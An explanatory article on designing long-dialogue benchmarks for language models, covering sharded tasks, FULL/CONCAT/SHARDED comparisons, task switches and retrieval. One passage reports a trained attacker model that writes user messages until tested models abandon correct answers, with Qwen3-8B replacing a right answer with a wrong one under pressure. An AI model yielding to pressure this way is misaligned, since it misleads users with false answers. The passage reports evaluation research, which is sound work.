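# How to design long-dialogue benchmarks that test the conversational reliability of language models

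## What a single-turn test cannot show

A long-dialogue benchmark is a set of test conversations, with a scoring rule, for measuring how well a language model keeps to what its user wants as an exchange goes on. A language model is a program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained to answer messages. A turn is one message, from the user or from the model. Most benchmarks for these models are single-turn tests, in which the model receives one complete request and writes one reply, which the tester scores. Exam questions, arithmetic problems and small programming exercises fit this form, which is cheap to run and easy to repeat.

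People using chat assistants often leave out details and supply them later, ask about something else in between, and change their minds. A good single-turn score is a poor guide to how a model copes with this. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks in one message and then spread over several, and every model did worse when the tasks were spread out. The single-message tests did not show the models' lack of conversational reliability, meaning how consistently a model does what the user currently wants as a conversation goes on and when the conversation is run again.

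### The history a model receives

A language model usually has no memory between messages, although a chat window makes it seem to have one. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, describes the interface as "stateless", which means the programmer's software sends the full conversation with every request. The model reads one message before its first reply and three before its second: the user's opening message, its own first reply, and the user's new message. Before its tenth reply, it reads nineteen messages, nine of which it wrote itself.

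OpenAI describes the same procedure for its models. Each request is independent, and the programmer appends the model's previous output to the next request. Both companies can also store the conversation on their servers, so the programmer doesn't have to resend it. The earlier text still counts as input, and OpenAI bills for all of it at each step.

A wrong detail in an early reply stays in the input for every later one, next to what the user wrote. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) use the term "context pollution" for the spread of reasoning errors, invented facts and habits of style from one reply to the next. In real conversations with four models, they replaced all the earlier model replies with one-sentence summaries, or kept only the latest exchange. Quality often held up, with about an eighth of the text. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*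 (2026) addresses the separate question of how much of the decline in long conversations comes from the model's own words. Its method, Turn Surgery, alters one model reply at a time and replays the recorded user messages to find the replies that matter.

The same arrangement lets a tester write the earlier turns, since, according to Anthropic's guide, the earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude. A tester can give every model the same scripted history and score only what comes next. This gives all models the same starting point, but it also removes the mistakes they would have made earlier, because somebody else wrote those replies. The alternative is a simulated user, a program (usually another language model) that writes the user's turns during the test. Each model then has to continue from its own replies, so no two models see quite the same conversation.

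### One booking and four wrong answers

Suppose a user asks a model to book a restaurant table for Friday at 7 pm and to use the 24-hour clock throughout the conversation. The model drafts a booking for two people on Friday at 19:00, although the user has not said how many are coming. In the second message, the user says there will be four guests and asks how long to boil an egg, which the model answers. In the third, the user says their sister has a table for six at the same restaurant on Saturday at 6 pm, and asks when she should leave if the journey takes 40 minutes. The model replies 17:20. In the fourth, the user moves their own booking to 8:30 pm and asks for the final booking in one line.

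The correct answer is "Friday, 20:30, four people".

The request for the 24-hour clock is a standing instruction, a rule the user sets once that applies to all later replies until the user withdraws it. Active requirements are those still in force, and at the last turn they include the 24-hour clock, Friday, 20:30 and four guests. A revision is a user turn that replaces an active requirement, as the fourth message does with seven o'clock. The egg and the sister's table are distractors, material that does not change the correct answer. The turn about the sister is also a task switch because it moves the conversation to a different task, and the fourth message switches back.

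Four wrong replies are easy to imagine, each with a different cause.

| Wrong final reply | Failure |
|---|---|
| Friday, 8:30 pm, four people | The model dropped the standing instruction |
| Saturday, 18:00, six people | The model answered the previous topic |
| Friday, 19:00, four people | The model used the replaced time |
| Friday, 20:30, two people | The model built on its own early guess |

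All four replies look like valid bookings, and a tester who records only right or wrong would score them all zero. Each failure in this example produces different details, so a verifier, a program that decides whether an answer is correct, can identify the failure by comparing the day, time and number of guests. If the sister's table had also been for two, a reply with two guests could have come from either her booking or the early guess.

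Guessing early is the failure that depends most on the conversational form. Laban and Hayashi found that models often fill in missing details in early turns, propose a full solution too soon, and then rely on that solution after the user has supplied the facts. The matched single-turn version, used for comparison, keeps the same task and correct answer but states the whole booking in one message, so the model has no missing number to guess and no old time to confuse with the new one. A model that writes "8:30 pm" there too has a problem with the instruction itself rather than with the conversation.

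### Separate subtasks and cumulative tasks

Adding turns is not enough to make a test of this kind. In many multi-turn benchmarks, each turn sets a new subtask that the tester can score on its own, though it may refer to earlier turns. Laban and Hayashi call these conversations episodic. In a cumulative conversation, each new piece of information changes the answer as a whole.

The booking is a fairly easy test, since changing the time doesn't change the number of guests. It becomes harder if the user wants the total price and the restaurant charges 30 euros a head before 20:00 and 40 euros after. The model's draft booking for two at 19:00 costs 60 euros. Changing the party to four raises the total to 120 euros, and moving the booking to 20:30 raises it to 160. To get 160, the model has to combine the number of guests from one message with the time from another, and an error in either makes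 the total wrong.

Laban and Hayashi found that two models translated no worse, by their measure, when the text arrived over several turns. They gave each model a ten-sentence German document to translate into English, either all at once or two sentences per turn, with the model translating everything received so far. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, GPT-4o scored 35.9 with the whole document and 40.9 over several turns, while GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 and 42.1. Both models had done much worse on tasks such as writing code when the information came in pieces. The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that a model can translate more or less sentence by sentence, so it never has to combine information from different turns. They add that BLEU is a crude measure of a document's coherence, so they may have missed some loss.

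A second comparison keeps the material fixed and varies the question. In *MARS-Bench*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) split the same live text commentary on basketball and ice hockey games into one, ten or twenty turns. When models had to update the score at every turn, most did better with more turns because each step was smaller, but in two versions of o3-mini, early mistakes accumulated instead. When the question asked for statistics from a whole quarter of the game, accuracy generally fell with more turns, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed about the same.

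Only cumulative conversations test whether a model integrates information across turns. In a purely episodic conversation, a model that reads only the latest exchange can often get full marks. Episodic conversations are still useful for checking, for example, that a model follows a change of topic, and they resemble much ordinary use. Huang, Choshen and colleagues found that 36.4% of the user turns in their real conversations were self-contained, and that many others needed only the previous exchange. A cumulative benchmark represents the more demanding uses of chat assistants, so its failure rate does not estimate how often an average conversation goes wrong.

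### From two turns to thirty-three

Early multi-turn tests for chat assistants were short. The turn counts here are the benchmarks' own, and most count a user's message and the reply as one turn. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories, each with one follow-up. One question asks for the value of 4x³ − 9x − 14 at x = 2, and its follow-up asks for an x that makes the expression zero. The first answer is 0, so a model that gets it right already knows that x = 2 answers the second question. The paper also argued for using a model judge, a language model that scores another model's replies, because GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. Many later benchmarks adopted this method.

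MT-Bench++ extended the MT-Bench dialogues to eight turns, according to the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025). *MT-Bench-101* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) added variety instead, with 1,388 dialogues of about three turns each, sorted into 13 tasks. In the topic shift task, the user changes the subject without warning. In the self-affirmation task, the user wrongly disputes a correct answer, and the model should stand by it. Bai and colleagues used scripted histories throughout and scored each dialogue by its lowest-scoring turn, reasoning that one bad reply can ruin a conversation.

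By 2025 the two-turn tests no longer separated the best models, and *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) used conversation histories of up to ten turns. MARS-Bench conversations average 33 turns, a length that clearly separated the models of the time. On questions about earlier events, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 55% at eight turns to 13% at 32, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 88% to 82%.

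Long-dialogue benchmarks also go out of date, and fixed test cases can do so very quickly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, re-examined the 73 self-affirmation cases in MT-Bench-101, which was published in February 2024. They found that the cases were saturated within a year, with newer models passing nearly all of them. Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen3 passed every case, and a third size of Qwen3 failed one.

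The researchers showed that the weakness was still there by training a small model to write the user's messages, rewarding it whenever the tested model backed down. With the better of two versions of this method for each model, the five newer models backed down in 21% to 58% of attempts. In one conversation, Qwen3-8B correctly named Novak Djokovic as the 2021 Australian Open champion and kept its answer after one angry message, but after a second it apologised and named Alexander Zverev instead.

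These percentages come from a deliberate search for failures, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would meet one. The saturation result also covers only one task and open-weight models (those anyone can download) of up to 32 billion parameters. On twenty cases from MultiChallenge that required the model to remember a user's preferences, three of the five models still failed the fixed versions 35% to 40% of the time, more often than they failed against the trained attacker. Fixed cases can therefore stay useful for a while, but a near-perfect score on old ones is weak evidence that a model no longer has the fault.

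### Construct validity and the order of decisions

That gap between passing the cases and having the ability concerns construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, traces the idea to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who in 1955 faced the problem of testing traits that nobody can observe directly. Kearns points out that users care whether a model can do mathematics, not how it scores on a particular mathematics benchmark.

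Scores are harder to interpret when conversations are long. A model may be marked wrong on the restaurant bill because it lost track of the guests, but also because it multiplies badly, the user's last message was ambiguous, or the judge misread a correct reply. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. One of its recommendations is to test separately any skill that a task requires but isn't meant to measure. In a dialogue benchmark, the matched single-turn version of a task tests many of these skills.

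Bean and colleagues want designers to justify each step from the definition of an ability to the final claim, and to start doing so early. For a long-dialogue benchmark, it makes sense to first decide which failures the benchmark should expose, then choose a cumulative task with a checkable answer, and then write the matched single-turn version. Designers often create the matched pair by dividing an existing single-turn request into shards, pieces of information that are each given in a separate turn. If models already fail the single-turn version, the designer needs to change the task before building a conversation around it.

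Next, the designer adds task switches, distractors and revisions, at first one at a time, so that a drop in the score has one likely cause. For each turn, the designer writes down the active requirements, because these determine the correct answer. The designer then chooses between a scripted history and a simulated user, depending on whether the benchmark should also measure the model's own early guesses. The next step is to run every conversation repeatedly and score the answers, using a verifier where a program can check them and a model judge where it cannot. Before publishing any result, the designer reads a sample of the failed conversations to estimate how many failures the model caused.

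## Pairing each conversation with a single-turn version of the same task

Suppose a model answers 46% of a set of database questions correctly when the user spreads each question over several messages. That score alone doesn't show why the model missed the rest. The questions may be hard for this model in any form. Whoever turned them into conversations may have dropped a condition, or worded it so unclearly that nobody could tell what the user wanted. Or the model may understand every message but fail to put them together, which is the failure a test of conversational reliability is meant to detect.

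A matched single-turn version shows whether a task is hard even without a conversation. One such version is not quite enough, because turning a request into a conversation changes its wording as well as splitting it across messages. A second single-turn version, with the new wording in one message, separates these effects. Laban and Hayashi built both versions for every task in their study, and many later studies copy the design.

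### Splitting a task into shards

Laban and Hayashi took their tasks from existing single-turn benchmarks, which already had correct answers and scoring programs. One is an arithmetic problem from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he needs to build up a pile of 60 for a fight with his sister. Eight melt in an hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and the answer is five hours.

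Split into shards, the problem goes roughly like this:

1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth message, three hours looks like a good answer, but the fifth message makes it wrong. A model that has already given that answer has to redo the calculation.

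The researchers set five rules for a valid set of shards. Together, the shards must carry all the information needed for the task. The first must state the overall goal. The rest must make sense in any order, so none may depend on another. The split should be as fine as possible, and the wording should stay close to the original. In the paper's notation, a request *q* consists of an intent *I* and clarifications *c*₁ to *c*ₘ. The shards are valid if they convey the same intent and clarifications, so that they have the same correct answer as the original request.

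Producing the shards takes four steps. First, a language model cuts the request into segments, and the researchers drop any task with fewer than three. The model then rewrites each segment as something a person might type and moves the question to the front. Next, the researchers check the rewriting automatically by running three versions ten times each: the original request, the shards joined into one message, and the joined shards with all but the first shuffled. They reject the task if either joined version gets less than 80% of the original's score. For example, if a model solves the original snowball problem all ten times, it must solve each joined version at least eight times. Finally, people read and edit the shards and decide whether to keep the task.

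This took about three hours of manual work per 100 tasks, far less than writing the conversations from scratch. However, the process kept only 45 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a set of basic Python exercises, because most of the others were too simple to yield enough shards. The results therefore apply to requests with several separate conditions.

Ten runs can miss a task that was damaged by rewording. If a model always solves the original but solves the reworded task only 70% of the time, it still has a 38% chance of solving the reworded task in eight or more runs. The task has to pass twice, once in order and once shuffled, which lowers the chance to about 15%. Some damaged tasks can still get through in a set of several hundred, so the manual step is worth keeping.

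### Five ways to present one task

The same shards can produce several kinds of test. Laban and Hayashi used five conditions, written in capitals by convention.

| Condition | What the model receives for the snowball problem |
|---|---|
| FULL | The original problem in one message |
| CONCAT | The five shards as a bulleted list in one message |
| SHARDED | The five shards in separate turns |
| RECAP | The SHARDED conversation, then a further turn that lists all five shards |
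| SNOWBALL | One new shard per turn, with all the earlier ones repeated |

SNOWBALL takes its name from the growing message and has nothing to do with Jay.

FULL is the plainest single-turn version of the task. CONCAT (short for "concatenated") keeps the rewording used in SHARDED but presents everything in a single turn. If a model succeeds at both but fails at SHARDED, it had enough information and could understand the wording, but failed when the information came a piece at a time.

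In the SHARDED condition, a simulated user reveals at most one shard per turn and chooses the one that best fits the model's last reply. If the model asks how fast Jay works, the user can answer with the third shard. Nobody tells the model that the request is incomplete or that more messages will follow. The conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer or the user runs out of shards. Its score is the score of the model's best answer.

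### What the 15 models scored

The main experiment tested about 600 tasks of six kinds under the FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED conditions. Each of 15 models attempted each task ten times per condition, which came to more than 200,000 conversations and cost around $5,000. The results below are the published scores averaged over the models.

| Task | What the model had to write | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
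|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A Python function | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database | A query in the database language SQL | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Actions | Commands to other software | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Math | The answer to a word problem | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Data-to-text | A caption for a table | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summary | A summary of about 20 documents, with citations | 22 | 21 | 14 |

The first four rows are percentages of correct answers. The last two use quality scales from 0 to 100, on which even good models score low, so scores are not comparable across rows. Two small models are missing from the summary row because the task's documents did not fit in their input.

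Every model did worse on every task in the SHARDED condition than in the FULL one. Stronger models did not clearly keep a larger share of their score. That share ranged from about 50% for OLMo 2, a small open model, to 66% for Llama 4 Scout. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on single-turn requests, kept 64.5%. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, lost about as much as the rest. Length can't explain the losses, because most of the tasks needed fewer than 8,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), well within what these models could handle.

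Laban and Hayashi give two different figures for the average drop in performance from single-turn requests to conversations. In their introduction, performance falls from 90% to 65%, a drop of 25 points, or 28% of the starting score. In their abstract, the drop is 39%. The 39% can be reproduced from the published scores by dividing each SHARDED score by the matching FULL score and averaging the ratios, first over tasks and then over models, which gives 61%. There is no obvious way to get 90 and 65 from the same scores. The averages on the four tasks with right or wrong answers are 84 and 49, and adding the other two tasks would lower both.

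The 39% is therefore the better figure to cite, as long as the reader knows that it is a relative loss, not a fall of 39 points. It also gives a lot of weight to drops from low starting scores. Cohere's Command A fell from 24.3 to 4.9 on summaries, a drop of only about 19 points that counts as 80%.

The models tested date from early 2025 or before, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and several generations have followed. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026), writing for the award committee, acknowledge concerns about "dated models" but consider the method and conclusions still relevant. Laban's team has since tested models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. According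 to the article, the new test compares SHARDED with CONCAT, whereas the 39% compares SHARDED with FULL. If the baselines do differ, the improvement is smaller than it looks, because the older models lost about 36% relative to CONCAT.

### Subtracting the effect of rewording

With three scores for the same tasks, a tester can divide the total loss into two parts:

FULL − SHARDED = (FULL − CONCAT) + (CONCAT − SHARDED)

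The first bracket is the loss from rewording and the second is the loss from delivery over several turns. GPT-4.1, the model with 46% on database questions, scored 93.0 with the original questions, 86.5 with the shards in one message and 46.0 in conversation. Rewording lowered its score by 6.5 points and delivery over several turns lowered it by another 40.5, about six-sevenths of the total loss.

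The division can come out very differently for another model or task.

| Model and task | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | Lost to rewording | Lost to delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 | 6.5 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, database | 64.1 | 47.7 | 25.9 | 16.4 | 21.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, actions | 95.4 | 96.0 | 33.3 | −0.6 | 62.7 |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 38.2 points lower in SHARDED than in FULL, but 16.4 points of that loss also appeared when it read the reworded question in a single message. A tester with only FULL and SHARDED would have attributed the whole loss to the conversation. Small models were generally more sensitive to rewording in this study. On average, the 15 models kept about 95% of their FULL score in the CONCAT condition, partly because the filter had already removed tasks on which rewording badly hurt performance.

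Later work using the same conditions has found larger gaps between FULL and CONCAT. In one set of results from *Found in Conversation* (2026), a study of how to train models to do better in conversations, one model scored 54.5 with FULL and 33.2 with CONCAT, while another scored 60.0 and 49.9. The study measures the loss in conversation from the CONCAT score, so the loss excludes the gap between FULL and CONCAT.

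The difference between CONCAT and SHARDED scores still reflects more than turn-taking. The simulated user lightly rewords each shard again to fit the conversation, so the wording differs between the two conditions. Some of the loss may also come from the simulated user's passivity, though researchers dispute this. But a model gets several chances to answer in SHARDED and only one in CONCAT, so the difference may understate the loss from turn-taking.

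RECAP and SNOWBALL repeat earlier messages to help show whether models do worse in conversation simply because they lose track of those messages. If so, the repetition should recover most of the lost performance. Laban and Hayashi tried both methods on the four tasks scored as right or wrong.

| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | RECAP | SNOWBALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |
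| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |

With RECAP, GPT-4o regained 17.5 of the 33.9 points it had lost. The final message contained everything in the CONCAT prompt, but the model still scored 14 points lower than with CONCAT. The remaining difference must come from what came before that message, which included the model's own earlier answers. RECAP also helps the model by adding another attempt and indicating that its previous solutions were wrong. A chat service couldn't easily copy RECAP, since nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. SNOWBALL doesn't have that problem, but GPT-4o regained only 6.2 points with it.

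A benchmark can produce a valid score without RECAP or SNOWBALL, but they are worth running on a sample when the designer wants to know whether a model forgot the user's requirements or kept relying on a bad draft.

### Two shards are enough, but not for translation

One objection to SHARDED is that few people give their requirements one at a time. Laban and Hayashi tested this by merging the eight shards of each of 31 tasks into seven, then six, and so on down to one. The information stayed the same, and only the number of messages changed. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both did worse with just two shards than with one. GPT-4o's 10th-percentile score fell from 81 with one message to 38 with two and 19 with eight, so more than two-thirds of the drop came with the first split.

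The researchers note that tasks with eight shards are more complicated than their usual ones, which have three to five. Even half of such a task gives a model a lot to guess about, which may explain why the first split did so much harm. Splitting a simple request into two turns might do less harm. The result still shows that a short conversation can expose the fault, so a designer who wants to study length has to vary it separately, for example by running the same task at two, four and eight turns.

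Translation is the exception because a model can add each new passage to its earlier reply without having to correct that reply. Using documents of 20 sentences and splitting them in different places did not change the results much.

This makes translation a useful negative control, a task on which scores should not drop. If splitting any text into messages lowered scores, translation scores would have dropped too. Laban and Hayashi hypothesize that models get lost only in tasks that meet three criteria: the model must write something new instead of picking out an answer, the request must contain enough conditions for at least three shards, and each shard must change the whole solution. The second criterion is slightly at odds with their own two-shard result, although those two shards contained the material of eight.

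### The same subtraction in systems that search for documents

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program (the retriever) finds passages related to the user's message and adds them to the model's input. A conversation can cause the retriever to find the wrong passages or the model to make poor use of the right ones. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, published in September, Handa and Azad (2026) adapted the sharding method to find out which happens. They simulated 1.5 million conversations, using 750 questions, ten models, seven retrievers and a version without retrieval.

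Their questions are multi-hop, meaning the answer depends on a chain of facts. One asks for the start date of the *Real Housewives* series from the largest city in the state where WEKL transmits. WEKL is a radio station in Augusta, Georgia, the state's largest city is Atlanta, and *The Real Housewives of Atlanta* began on October 7, 2008. In the sharded version, the user first asks when a certain series started, then says it is a *Real Housewives* series, then that it is from the largest city of a state, and finally that WEKL transmits in that state. In one run, Llama 3.3 70B gave the date of the New York series after the second message and the correct date after the fourth.

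At the third message of that run, the retriever received only the latest message, about the largest city of an unnamed state, and returned irrelevant passages about a temple in Taiwan and a Chinese film. Handa and Azad compared this setup with one that gives the retriever all the user's messages so far. Scores fell from FULL to SHARDED by an average of 5.1 points (11.7%) with all the messages and 7.1 points (16.3%) with only the latest, on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

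Dividing the loss into rewording and delivery shows how differently the retrievers behave. These figures are for searches with the full history.

| Retriever | FULL | Lost to rewording | Lost to delivery | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 36.5 | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| HippoRAG2 | 50.6 | 7.1 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| HippoRAG | 45.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| No retrieval | 23.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

BM25, a long-established method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, is very sensitive to rewording. Its top five results contained 45.6% of the passages needed for the answer with the original questions, but only 18.6% with the shards in a single message. Spreading the shards over several turns helped, because each turn brought another search that could find a missing passage. HippoRAG is less sensitive to phrasing because it first uses a language model to pick out the names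 in the query. It found slightly more of the needed passages with the shards in a single message than with the original questions, and most of its loss came from delivering the shards over several turns.

BM25 and HippoRAG2 have nearly the same total loss, but without CONCAT we couldn't tell that spreading the task over turns partly offset the loss from rewording in one and had almost no effect in the other. A developer who saw only BM25's total loss of 6.5 points might try to improve how the model handles conversations, when the first thing to fix is how the system turns messages into search queries.

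Models scored lower in conversations even when the search had worked. Handa and Azad compared about 55,000 pairs of runs in which both the single-turn version and the conversation had retrieved every passage needed. The single-turn versions averaged 73.7 and the conversations 62.1. The loss ranged from 4 points for Gemma 4 31B to 19 for Qwen3 14B. These pairs are the easier cases and make up less than a quarter of the total, but they show that better retrieval alone would not remove the problem.

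#### Leaked answers and the 80% rule

Multi-hop questions needed different rules for the shards. Clues such as "that state" only make sense after an earlier clue, so Handa and Azad dropped the requirement that shards work in any order and fixed their sequence. They also found that the model writing the shards sometimes revealed intermediate answers, a problem the original rules did not directly address. In the radio station example, the shard "the state is Georgia" would do the first step of the reasoning for the tested model. At other times, the model writing the shards turned a clue into a separate question, such as who voices the cartoon character Glenn Quagmire, which shows the tested model how to break the problem down. The new rules forbid both. They also forbid fixing vague or clumsy wording from the original question, because that would make the conversation easier than the question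 it is paired with.

Handa and Azad kept the rule that CONCAT must score at least 80% of FULL and applied it to runs without retrieval. All five of their question sets passed, with ratios between 86% and 93%. Two of the ten models, Llama 3.1 8B (67%) and Qwen3 8B (78%), fell short individually. The largest model in each family averaged 94%, so the low scores more likely came from the small models' sensitivity to wording than from information lost in the shards.

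Llama 3.1 8B's results also show that a comparison without CONCAT can mislead. On the same scale, it scored 10.6 with FULL, 7.1 with CONCAT and 11.1 with SHARDED. It lost a third of its score to rewording and regained it over the turns, where it had more chances to answer. Comparing only the single-turn score (FULL) with the conversation score (SHARDED) would hide that loss and make the model look immune to the problem.

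Whether shards pass the rule also depends on the system used to test them. With BM25 as the retriever, CONCAT kept only 68% of the FULL score, so the same shards would have failed. The rule is meant to check whether the shards still contain the question, and a weak retriever can lower the CONCAT score even when they do, so Handa and Azad's choice to test without retrieval makes sense.

Leaks are harder to catch with this rule because it sets only a lower limit on CONCAT's score. If a shard reveals part of the answer, CONCAT becomes easier and the pair passes easily. Designers should therefore check pairs where CONCAT scores well above FULL as closely as those where it scores below.

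### Checking a pair before using it

The easiest check, which needs no model, is to have someone who has not seen the original request solve the task from the shards alone. If they get a different answer or have to ask a question, the shards leave something out. The same person can then remove one shard at a time and see whether the answer changes. In the snowball problem, removing the melting rate changes the answer, but removing the shard about the sister does not. A shard that doesn't affect the answer is harmless, but it makes the conversation longer without making the task harder, so it shouldn't count towards the number of requirements.

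Next, the designer runs FULL and CONCAT several times with at least two strong models, and adds a shuffled CONCAT if the shards are supposed to work in any order. The 80% rule is a reasonable minimum for a single task, but an average that low across the whole benchmark would be worrying, because the score would have fallen by a fifth before any conversation began.

The two versions must differ only in wording and delivery. Background material (such as a database's layout), model settings and answer format all have to match. *MAIGO* (2026), another study of training methods, requires the same answer format in its FULL and SHARDED versions, so a model has to solve the task and present the result properly in both. If only one version told the model to answer with a bare number, the difference in scores might reflect how well a program extracts answers from the replies.

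The scores themselves often point to what is wrong.

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| FULL is already low | The task is too hard, and there is little left to lose in conversation |
| CONCAT is far below FULL, even for strong models | A shard has lost or distorted a requirement |
| CONCAT is far below FULL, but only for small models | The models are sensitive to wording, and the shards are probably sound |
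| CONCAT is far above FULL | A shard leaks an intermediate answer or clears up something vague in the original |
| Shuffled CONCAT is far below ordered CONCAT | A shard depends on an earlier one |
| SHARDED equals FULL for every model | The task falls into separate parts, or an early shard gives the answer away |

The last sign can also mean that the models have become good at conversations. To tell which explanation is right, the designer can read the early turns of some successful runs. If the models waited for the missing facts, or dropped a wrong guess once they had them, the pair is working as intended. If they had already answered correctly after the second of five shards, the later shards were not needed and the designer should remove the task.

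All of these checks assume that the user only adds information. When the user changes a requirement halfway through, joining the messages into a list produces a contradictory request, so tasks with changed requirements need their own single-turn control.

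## Mixing topics and switching tasks

When a user switches tasks, joining the messages no longer gives a usable single-turn version, because the joined message contains two requests. The designer has to choose which request to score, usually the last, and decide which earlier details should affect its answer. If a user books a restaurant and then asks how long to boil an egg, the booking details should have no effect. If the user instead asks for a taxi to the restaurant, the taxi has to suit the time of the booking and the number of guests.

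Designers mix topics in four main ways.

| Design | Example | What it tests | How to keep the right answer clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean switch | The user books a table, then asks about boiling an egg | Ignoring earlier material | Make the last message complete on its own |
| Switch that carries details over | The user books a table, then a taxi to it | Keeping some details and dropping others | List the details that carry over |
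| Return | After the egg, the user goes back to the unfinished booking | Recovering requirements and progress | Name the task to resume |
| Interleaving | The user plans a dinner, a trip and a shopping list by turns | Keeping several sets of requirements apart | Show in every message which task it belongs to |

### Switching to an unrelated task

A benchmark can test a clean switch between tasks with only a scripted history of one task and a final question from another. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) built such conversations from five datasets and compared each final answer with the model's answer to the same question without any history. After six turns of news summarisation, four models' accuracy on abstract algebra questions fell by between 8% and 23% of its value without history. After six turns of classifying film reviews, algebra accuracy fell by 9% in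 GPT-4 but rose by 12% in Mistral 7B. When classifying film reviews was the final task, all but one of the changes in accuracy were under 3%. An unrelated history therefore does not always reduce accuracy, so a benchmark needs several pairs of tasks to support a general claim.

Comparing against an empty history also can't show whether a drop in score comes from the switch or from having any history at all. *Multimodal Task Interference* (Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura, 2026) instead used a history of the same task as the control. With three earlier examples, switching from text tasks to image tasks lowered four models' scores by 16% to 40%, while the opposite switch lowered them by at most 6%. Some of the larger drop may come from losing the image examples, which also show the model how short its answers should be. The two controls isolate different effects, so it is worth running both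 and testing each switch in both directions.

Splicing two recorded conversations is another low-effort method, and the designer knows exactly where the topic changes. Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Continuity*, asked ten models to answer each user message, say whether it changed the topic, and list the earlier messages they needed. The correct list at a splice is empty, so the over-carry rate is the share of splices at which a model lists any messages. In factual conversations, this rate was 88% for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.2% for GPT-4o. In personal chat, GPT-4o-mini detected most changes of topic but listed old messages every time. An opening phrase such as "switching gears" lowered o3's rate in personal chat from 31% to 18%. Most models were also worse at detecting switches that came later in the conversation.

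Sinha and colleagues did not score the answers, so a high over-carry rate doesn't show that the old material made a reply worse. The correct label is also debatable in personal chat. For example, one of their new topics begins with the user's parents asking whether there are any baked goods, which could easily continue an earlier conversation about family. For a clean switch, the safest final message is one that people answer the same way with and without the history.

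#### Stitching on an unclear question

Sometimes a model should reply to the last message with a question. For *MTRAG-UN*, a benchmark for assistants that search documents, Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) took questions that lacked essential information and added some of them to the ends of existing conversations. In about three-quarters of the tasks with unclear questions, the question was on the same topic as the conversation or a very similar one. In the rest, the topic was different, so the model had to notice the switch and also ask what the user meant. In one reference reply, the assistant asks whether the user is talking about Ellen Ochoa or Kalpana Chawla, both astronauts.

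Stitching conversations together can accidentally supply the information missing from an unclear question. If the earlier conversation was about Chawla, a question about "the astronaut" becomes clear, and a model is right to answer it directly. Rosenthal and colleagues had people check the stitched conversations and remove such cases. Models scored consistently low on the unclear questions, usually because they chose a plausible meaning and answered. The published scores combine same-topic and different-topic conversations, so they don't show how much the switch added to the difficulty.

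### Carrying details into a new task

A switch that carries details over is harder to build, because the answer must depend on some of the earlier conversation but not the rest. Tack, Laban and Neville solved this in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (July 2026) by starting from the last turn and working backwards.

They describe what the user wants at each turn as a function and its arguments. The function is the task, such as finding a restaurant, and the arguments are the details it needs, such as the city and the type of food. In symbols, the intent at turn *t* is (*f*ₜ, *C*ₜ, *R*ₜ, *y*ₜ), where *f* is the function, *C* the full set of arguments, *R* the arguments revealed so far and *y* the correct answer. (The paper writes *R* as *C* with a superscript.) Three kinds of change can then occur:

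- In a reveal, *R* grows while *f* and *C* stay the same. The user has asked for a restaurant in New York and adds that they are vegan.
- In a revision, the value of a revealed argument changes. New York becomes Brooklyn.
- In a switch, *f* changes and some arguments carry over. The user now wants to book a table.

Each dialogue is built from a single-turn question with a known answer. One question in the study asks for the name of an ancient village in a National Historic Landmark that dates to A.D. 1350, has a trail of 1,100 to 1,500 feet and lies 34 to 36 miles from Santa Fe's airport. A language model separates the function (naming the village) from the three arguments. It then invents a wrong value for the user to correct later, such as A.D. 1400 instead of A.D. 1350. It also invents a task to come earlier in the dialogue that shares some of the details, such as finding the length of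 the trail at a landmark near Santa Fe. Adding more earlier tasks in the same way makes the chain longer.

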